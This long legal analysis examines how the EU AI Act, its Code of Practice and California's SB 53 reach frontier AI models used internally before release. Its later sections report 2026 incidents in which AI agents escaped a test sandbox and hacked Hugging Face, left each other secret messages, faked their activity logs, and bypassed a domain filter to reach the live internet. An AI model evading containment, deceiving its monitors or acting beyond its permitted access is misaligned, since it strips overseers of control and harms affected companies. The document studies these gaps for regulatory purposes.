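The first step is hard to deny, because a model can't run experiments or edit a code base until someone connects it to the computers it will work on. The second step is plausible when the staff using the model are in Dublin. If a developer's staff are all in San Francisco, it isn't obvious that its own use is "in the Union", and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody knows how the courts will read those words.

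The third step is the most doubtful, because the exception for purely internal processes is in the same recital. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even where the rule about built-in models would otherwise cover the model. Pistillo quotes the exception only in a footnote. He also says the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. The full example is limited to processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union, so it supports covering only some internal use.

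Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered in-house systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company's narrow in-house tools could be subject to it while its most powerful models were not. That would be an odd result for a law concerned with systemic risk. This is a reason to prefer his reading where the text is ambiguous, but Article 2(1)(a) is fairly clear about models.

### What is left of the dispute

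The European Commission has taken a position between the two sides. According to its FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least if" it meets one of the two conditions in the guidelines: the use is essential to a product or service provided to third parties in the Union, or it affects people's rights there. The words "at least" seem to allow for other cases, but recital 97 rules out most of them by exempting internal use that meets neither condition. Almost the only cases left are uses connected to customers outside the Union, such as an in-house process that is essential to a product sold only in Brazil. It would be difficult to describe that as placing a model on the Union market.

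If the courts follow both the recital and the Commission, the practical question is what "essential" means, and the guidelines don't define it. Suppose an unreleased model checks every answer from a public chatbot before a customer in Munich sees it. The service can't operate as designed without the model, so the use is essential on any sensible reading. Now suppose engineers use the model to write much of the chatbot's code. The chatbot would keep running without the model, though the company might struggle to maintain or improve it. Using the model to generate training data for next year's chatbot is even less directly connected to the current service. This kind of internal use worries people most, because a capable model may be speeding up the development of an even more capable one.

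Developers could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts a model or system that a company built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, in which scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not one used to find ways to run the company's chips more efficiently.

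The analogy helps on the question of purpose, but it is weak on scale because, as Pistillo himself notes, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. A developer claiming the exception could also cite the EU's data protection law, which takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. The words "sole purpose" are a bigger obstacle. A developer that sells one version of a model and keeps another for research can't easily claim the exception for the research version if both come from the same pre-training run, because the Commission regards them as one model.

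### Models that the developer does plan to sell in the EU

The Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the large pre-training run. The lifecycle determines how far back the duties reach for a model the Act covers, but not whether the Act covers the model. A large model that will never leave the company is therefore not covered merely because its lifecycle has begun. Pistillo also warns against confusing the two questions.

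Suppose two developers build identical models, each with twelve times the EU's compute threshold. The first plans to sell its model in Europe next autumn. It must submit a threshold notice, probably before training starts, and the European Commission expects it to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from the start of pre-training, including during any months when only its staff use the model. The second developer wants its model only to speed up its own research in California and has no European plans. On the narrower reading of the Act, it has no obligations, even though its staff may be using the model in the same ways as the first developer's staff.

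Even for the first model, a developer might object that it owes nothing before the sale, because under Recital 97 the obligations for models should apply once the models are on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts development before then. This objection is weak against the duty to notify, because the deadline can fall before training ends, which would make little sense if the duty began only with a sale. It is somewhat stronger against the duty to assess risks during development, because there the Commission relies mainly on recitals that mention the model's entire lifecycle.

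The developer of the second model might decide after a year to sell it in Europe. The model would have passed the compute threshold long before, and Article 52 sets no separate deadline for this situation. The sensible reading is that the notice is due as soon as the company makes that decision, and at most two weeks later. By then, its staff would have had a very capable model for a year without the Commission knowing. The Commission would also struggle to prove that the company had intended a European launch from the beginning, since the evidence would be in the company's own emails and planning documents.

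### Claude Mythos in Europe

The first prominent test of these rules came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to CMS, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a corporate network, compared with 16 for the next best model.

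Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were roughly 200 of these organisations, including the US government. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the companies were mainly American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase.

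Anthropic gave partners in its Glasswing programme access to Mythos in April. Under California's law, whether this was a deployment depends on the programme's main purpose. If the partners were mainly testing the model for Anthropic, the exception for evaluation applies. If they were mainly repairing their own software, Anthropic deployed Mythos then, months before any release to the public. The published descriptions of Glasswing mention both purposes, but repairing software seems to have been the main one.

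The EU position was less clear. CMS saw little doubt that Mythos would be a systemic-risk model but questioned whether the EU had any authority over it yet. Supplying a model to companies in the United States doesn't place it on the Union market. Partners such as Apple sell software in Europe, but using Mythos to find a flaw in a program is different from building Mythos into the program. A fix that Mythos wrote might count as output used in the Union, which could bring the system under Article 2(1)(c), but applying the duties for models would take a further step.

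CMS also thought that Glasswing was probably not testing in real-world conditions, so Anthropic could probably fall back on the exemption for research and testing. That is debatable, since the partners were looking for real flaws in software already in use.

Without waiting for this question to be settled, Commission officials met Anthropic on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. On 17 April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. He pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can comply with the Act. He said the Code included an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as quoted in RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber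 security models, Commission says*.

Regnier may have meant only that a developer has to assess risks while it is still deciding whether to launch in Europe, which would fit the Commission's view of the lifecycle. Or he may have meant that the Code covers models that will never launch in Europe. That reading is harder to defend, because the Code describes ways of meeting the Act's obligations and can't widen the Act. Even if it were right, the obligation would come from Anthropic's signature, so a developer that hadn't signed the Code wouldn't have it.

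Other officials linked their powers more closely to the European market. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told lawmakers at a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that from 2 August Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she hoped the company would have met its commitments under the Code if and when it released Mythos to the public. Regnier said more firmly that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

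Meanwhile the Commission depended on what Anthropic was willing to share. On 4 May Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Anthropic had briefed officials on the technical details of the model's cyber capabilities and risks, and that the Commission was assessing the implications under EU law, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). A week later Regnier said there had been four or five meetings, but the Commission still had no access to the model. Schaefer noted that the Commission had not used its power to designate Mythos as a systemic-risk model. At the end of May officials planned to travel to San Francisco to learn more about the model and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

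The first offer went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let the agency join Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Before they had agreed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models. Some companies already in the programme kept the preview, but Constantin reports that ENISA was cut off. ENISA had probably never had working access, since the Commission said on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA got a successor model, Mythos 5, in September.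 Selected partners had by then had it for three months, according to Euronews's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Anthropic had also made a less powerful version of Mythos more widely available before the US order. If that version reached customers in the EU and came from the same pre-training run as the preview, the Commission would regard the two as one model, and Anthropic would have placed it on the market in the ordinary way. The doubts about Glasswing would then matter only for the weeks before the wider launch. Outsiders can't confirm whether the two versions share a pre-training run because they don't have Anthropic's account of its training runs.

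No public source confirms that Anthropic sent a threshold notice for Mythos or reports that it failed to. This is weak evidence either way, because the Act does not require the company or the Commission to announce a notice. If Mythos took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and Anthropic always meant to offer it in Europe eventually, the notice was due whether or not Glasswing counted as placing on the market, and probably before training ended. Anthropic more likely than not had that intention, because reports described Glasswing as a step before a wider release. The Commission's requests for information in April and May don't show that a notice was missing, since a valid notice did not have to mention hacking.

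The argument over the Act's reach has since moved to other incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers were disputing whether the Act applied.

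## What EU regulators receive between the notice and release

The threshold notice gives the AI Office a compute estimate. Article 55 of the AI Act separately makes the developer responsible for assessing whether the model could help someone make a virus or break into a power company. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties as risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These duties are legally binding on every developer of a systemic-risk model.

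Of the duties in Article 55, only incident reporting requires the developer to send the AI Office anything without being asked. If a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, found a serious problem and fixed it, Article 55 would not itself require the developer to send the results to anyone. Developers make their routine filings under a voluntary document.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

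Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

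In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that may never train a model above the threshold. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so its commitments on systemic risk are the same as OpenAI's. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not on the list.

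A company that hasn't signed the Code must still send the threshold notice and meet every obligation in Article 55, but it has to show in some other way that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it must report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. It may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

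The FAQ sets no date for a non-signatory's report. Meta could therefore have to tell the AI Office how it manages a new model's risks, but with no fixed deadline before release. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, so a company that disliked the Code's deadlines could leave a week before a launch.

### The safety framework

The first filing under the Code is the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company describes how it will manage systemic risk across its models. The company must confirm the framework, by obtaining its own internal approvals, within four weeks of the threshold notice and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

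The two-week limit matters when the notice comes late. Suppose extra reinforcement learning pushes a company's first large model over the compute threshold, and the company sends its notice on 1 June for a launch on 20 June. It has to confirm its framework by 6 June. If it needs until 13 June, it has to move the launch to 27 June to comply with the Code.

A framework contains "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. A tier for cyber offence might begin when a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without help. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by its existing models. This estimate may be the most useful part for a regulator because it concerns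 models that may not exist yet.

The framework also sets trigger points for lighter tests during development, for instance each time training compute doubles. The company runs these tests and acts on the results but does not have to send them to the AI Office as they come in.

The framework covers a company's methods, so the company does not need a new one for each model. A signatory preparing its fifth large model may already have a confirmed framework on file. Unless the signatory changes that framework, the AI Office may receive no scheduled document between the notice for the model and the day the model goes on the market.

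### The Model Report

The document that deals with the danger of a particular model is the Safety and Security Model Report. Before placing the model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment: identify the systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. The report sets out the results. Measures 7.1 and 7.3 of the Code require it to cover the following:

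- Capabilities: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, how the developer trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the developer's other models on the market.
- Evaluations: all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring, the methods testers used to draw out the model's full abilities, and comparisons with human performance where they apply. The developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
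- Mitigations: every safety measure and its limitations, the security measures that protect the model, and the kinds of attacker they are meant to stop.
- Use in developing other models: how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models.
- Plans: in general terms, how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how its more advanced models may differ from the current ones.

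The random samples are a sensible requirement. If a developer reported that its model failed 95% of the tasks in a virology test, a reader with the transcripts could see whether the model lacked the knowledge or merely refused to answer. Five samples are too few to check the percentage, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The AI Office learns about some internal use from the report's items on developing other models. If engineers spent six months using a model to write training code for its successor, that belongs in the report. But the AI Office receives the report only when the model goes on the market, after those six months are over.

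A model that never goes on the market gets no report of its own. Developers may still mention it in reports on other models, because they have to describe how their more advanced models may differ. Signatories also have to update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed. A company could therefore keep its public model unchanged while developing a much stronger one in-house, and no scheduled update would be due in which to mention it.

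The report must also justify the developer's conclusion, under its own criteria, that the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that conclusion would fail, and describe how the developer decided to proceed. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies need not disclose judgement calls, such as what they count as safe or when they stop testing, as decisions they made, and proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. The objection is slightly overstated for signatories, who must explain the decision to proceed and keep records of other key decisions for the AI Office. But the AI Office has to request those records, and a developer can justify the test it chose without mentioning a harder one it considered and dropped.

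Signatories must attach any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify not having used any. The Future Society and other organisations argue in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the most demanding obligations still depend on companies' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

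### How long the AI Office has to read the report

The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market". *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says developers submit the report "prior to release", but a developer can meet the deadline by sending it a few hours before launch, which leaves the AI Office little or no time to read it before the model is released.

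A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that makes models much cheaper to build, but it does not have to contain the evaluation results. For up to three weeks, the AI Office could therefore know why the developer thinks the model is safe enough but lack most of the evidence.

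In an example timeline, the developer of Model X, the hypothetical model with twelve times the threshold compute, places it on the market on 1 September 2027. Model X is the developer's first systemic-risk model.

| Date | Event or last day for a filing | Law or Code? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer estimates the training compute | |
| 15 March | Threshold notice | Law |
| 12 April | Internal approval of the framework | Code |
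| 19 April | AI Office gets the framework | Code |
| 27 May | Pre-training ends | |
| 1 September | Placing on the market; Model Report, or interim report if delayed | Code |
| 22 September | Full Model Report, if delayed | Code |

The developer has no scheduled filings in the 135 days between 19 April and 1 September. During that time it finishes training the model, tests it and may use it internally. The AI Office has known about the model since March, but it doesn't receive the test results before launch day unless it asks for them or the developer volunteers them.

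How long the AI Office has to read the report before public release also depends on where the developer first supplies the model. If the developer supplies Model X to a bank in Frankfurt on 1 July, the report is due that day, and the AI Office has two months to read it before the public launch in September. If the developer launches in the United States in September and in Europe in November, the report is due in November, two months after the American public got the model.

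A different rule applies to later versions. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the model's earlier safety justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before making the changed model available. It has five business days after confirming the update to give the AI Office access to the report. If it confirms the update on launch day, customers can have the new version for a week before the AI Office sees the assessment.

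One defence of this timing is that the Code was not meant to create a licensing system. Signatories commit not to proceed with developing, selling or using a model unless they find its risks acceptable, and having to explain their reasons to a regulator in writing may make them more careful. The AI Office can follow up after launch, and the Act gives it powers to restrict a model. Acting after launch works reasonably well for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can change or withdraw, but badly for open weights, which the developer can't take back.

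The AI Office can also get information earlier by asking for it. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for such requests. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. But officials need some idea of what is unusual about an unreleased model to ask a good question about it, and they can learn little about that from a compute estimate.

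### Serious incidents before release

The AI Office can receive incident reports at any time, because Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty applies to both signatories and non-signatories.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches to this list and sets fixed reporting deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

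| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

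These incidents can happen before release. The Code covers the model's entire lifecycle, and the Act's definition doesn't require the system to have customers. If an unreleased model copied its weights to an outside server during a test, a signatory would have five days to report it. A non-signatory could argue that the copying alone had not yet caused any of the harms in the Act's definition, or that the exemption for testing before a model is on the market applied. If the model tried and failed to copy its weights, that would be a near miss, and neither company would have to file an incident report.

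In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The case shows that a developer's own testing can lead to an incident report even when no customer is involved.

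OpenAI did not file a report on every incident. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report, and that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That reading is defensible if the agents did no serious harm, but it leaves the AI Office relying on outsiders for early signs of trouble.

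The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026). Uuk adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

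## California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use

Section 22757.12(d) of California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, even if they never release those models. Developers largely decide what the summaries contain and when to send them. In the EU, by contrast, a developer that keeps a large model for its own research may have no obligations to regulators.

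### The wording of section 22757.12(d)

The California Legislature's text states this duty in one sentence. The duty applies to "a large frontier developer", so a partner company that tries out an unreleased model does not have to file a summary.

The developer must send "a summary", but the law doesn't specify what it must contain. The law does list the required contents of other documents, with four items for an incident report and seven for the most basic transparency report. A developer could probably comply with half a page that describes its assessments and their conclusions, without test results or a planned release date. The developer can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that mentioned a reassuring test but omitted an alarming one could break that rule.

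The summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk", which probably includes assessments that found no material risk. A developer might argue that these don't count, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk. That argument is weak because the section on OES's filing system refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which plainly includes them.

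The risk must result from "internal use", which the law doesn't define. The definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, which suggests that use doesn't include development. On that reading, a developer that assessed whether a model could escape during training would not have to summarise the assessment, because nobody was using the model yet. But legislators counted a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" among the risks of internal use, and a model can do that in training too. A careful developer would therefore summarise its assessments of risks from both training and use.

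The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and gives to OES in writing. OES doesn't have to agree to the schedule. The provision ends with "written updates, as appropriate", which most naturally means updates to the schedule. It could also mean updates to the summaries. A developer might then have to write to OES between filings if something important changed.

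### Whether developers have to assess anything

Subdivision (d) alone doesn't oblige anyone to make an assessment, because a developer that hasn't made one has nothing to summarise. Any such obligation has to come from the safety framework that each large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with.

Under subdivision (a)(10), the framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Under (a)(4), it must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Because developers have to comply with their own frameworks, these descriptions become enforceable. A company that writes only that it considers internal risks where appropriate has committed to very little, but if it writes that it tests every model before more than 100 employees can use it,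 it has to run those tests and then summarise them for OES.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, suggests that a framework could state that the company doesn't assess internal use at all. According to the analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. Legislators had written a direct duty before, in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to assess each model before deploying it.

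The final text of SB 53, however, supports the view that developers must assess the risk from internal use. A developer can hardly describe its approach to assessing a risk that it never assesses, and the act instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. This is the better reading, but it has little practical effect because the developer still chooses the method, depth and frequency of its assessments.

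The word "extensively" also matters, because problems can appear while only a few people are using a model. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Staff then saw unwanted behaviour that the company's deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, created new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. A developer whose framework committed it to a review only before extensive use would not have had to do one at that stage. OpenAI would have to summarise the new evaluations for OES only if they dealt with catastrophic risk, and much unwanted behaviour doesn't involve that kind of risk.

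### Hard cases

A developer can lawfully release a model before telling OES about its assessment of the model's internal use, because subdivision (d) doesn't tie the filing to the release. Suppose a developer files a summary on 31 March, finishes assessing the internal use of a new model on 3 April, and starts using it internally the next day. It releases the model on 20 June and files its next summary on 30 June. OES learns of the assessment 88 days after it was finished and ten days after the model's release. OES could read the transparency report that the developer has to publish by the release date, but it would have known nothing during the 11 weeks of internal use.

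Another developer tells OES that it will file once a year, in January. It assesses a model in February, uses it from March and replaces it in November, so OES first hears about the model after the developer has stopped using it. The developer could argue that a year is reasonable because the law requires it to review its whole framework only once a year. The Attorney General could answer that legislators chose three months as the default, and that a company may build, use and release a model in less than a year. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument but would have to go to court. The law would also allow a schedule tied to events, such as a summary within a week of each assessment, which would be more useful to OES than the three-month default.

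Suppose Model X needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations over a 56-day training run, and engineers start using an unfinished version on day 40, after about 8.5 × 10^25 operations. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26, which this version was not. But the law also treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if an unfinished model can already be one. The developer should therefore probably include the model in its summary. From day 47, when training passes 10^26, the model clearly qualifies.

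The compute threshold matters more for a model whose developer plans to stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations. Employees can use that model for years without the developer having to send OES a summary, however capable it is. If later reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10^25, the model becomes a frontier model and the duty begins. It isn't clear whether the next summary has to cover older assessments, although the words "any assessment" suggest that it does.

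A company may well have assessed such a model for its own purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, depends on legal compute thresholds, but its separate Preparedness Framework, which covers its own approach to severe risks, does not. OpenAI could therefore have assessed a dangerous smaller model without having a duty to tell California about it.

**A developer with $400 million in revenue** is below the revenue threshold, so it files no summaries and needs no framework. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue test in a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model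 and cited a warning against such tests from the governor's working group on frontier AI. The objection is a good one as far as internal use goes, because a start-up can pay for a huge training run with investors' money long before it has many customers. The public also knows least about its models at that stage.

**Faster AI research.** If a developer finds that its model lets researchers do a year's work in three months, it can leave that out of its summary, even though many people would want a government to know. Faster research isn't a catastrophic risk under the law, which requires a single incident of a listed kind. The developer would have to summarise an assessment of whether the same model, running experiments unattended, might evade the developer's control and cause a disaster large enough to meet the definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), in a Carnegie Endowment report on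 implementing SB 53, says California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internally used models. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10–0 in the summer of 2025. Legislators then rewrote much of it on the Assembly floor, and it went back to the committee for a hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

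According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They took assessments of internal use out of the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries for OES. They also:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
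- limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

According to the committee's analysis, legislators kept some reporting on internal use because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and transparency reports cover only released models. The analysis also quotes the governor's working group, which warned that capable systems may learn to deceive the people overseeing them and noted that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

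The analysis gives no reason for the secrecy beyond the opposition's concerns. Legislators added in the act that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold a developer's general conclusions or the fact that it made an assessment. The working group had made much the same distinction, saying that developers could publish general details about risks without undermining security but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully.

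The change gave the public less information without clearly giving the state more, since OES could have read public assessments too. But developers may be franker in a confidential document.

The business groups objected even to the confidential version, calling quarterly filing unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from OES. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed.

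### Incident reports

OES can also learn about an unreleased model from a report of a critical safety incident. Every frontier developer has to report these, whatever its revenue, within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
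- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the Assembly committee, the developer must still report the incident to OES within 15 days.

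The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. OES could learn from that last item that something has gone wrong with a model the public has never seen. The business groups complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law allows the developer to file an amended report later.

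A more serious problem for early warning is that three of the four definitions require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft to the AI Office. California can receive a warning before anyone is harmed only under the deception category, which has several conditions.

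### The Hugging Face hack

The first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. An OES spokesperson said legislators had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two explanations: the hack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The lack of harm rules out three of the categories, but the exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. It applies to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI designed this one to measure how well its models could hack.

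In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring.

The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OES could reasonably say that breaking into one company to steal test answers falls far short of causing $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and falsify records of it seem more likely to cause a disaster than anyone previously had reason to think. The case was closer than Snow's answer implied, although Snow answered before the investigators published their findings.

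### The September 2026 pause

OpenAI's next containment failure happened during training on 20 September 2026. An agent was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of domain names and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

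Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

If the model counted as a frontier model, the deception category is again the only one that might require OpenAI to report the incident to OES, because nobody is known to have stolen weights, been hurt or suffered catastrophic damage. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply this time, because the agent was in training. But getting around a control by finding a hole in a filter isn't obviously deceptive, and the published account doesn't describe the agent hiding what it was doing or misleading anyone. The argument for a report would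 be much stronger if the agent had disguised its traffic to look like requests to the stored copy.

Whether the incident increased catastrophic risk is also debatable. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case (its structured argument that the work was safe) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When such an assumption fails, the risk looks higher than OpenAI had believed. Still, a visit to a chatbot is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. On the public facts, OpenAI probably didn't owe OES an incident report.

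Even if it did, the report might have come too late to influence the pause. If OpenAI discovered the incident on the day it happened, the 15-day reporting period ended on 5 October, four days after the pause ended.

The internal-use summary might have covered more. OpenAI's safety case was an assessment of some kind, and the pause also covered the use of models with tools, which would include much of its staff's own use. Under a strict reading of the law, OpenAI could still have left the incident out, because training is development, not use. On the default schedule, a summary mentioning the incident could have reached OES as late as mid-December. The public read about it within a week because OpenAI chose to publish an account.

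### Filing and enforcement in 2026

Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure online portal through which OES accepts both kinds of filing. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. The page quotes subdivision (d) but gives no summary template or guidance on how much detail to include.

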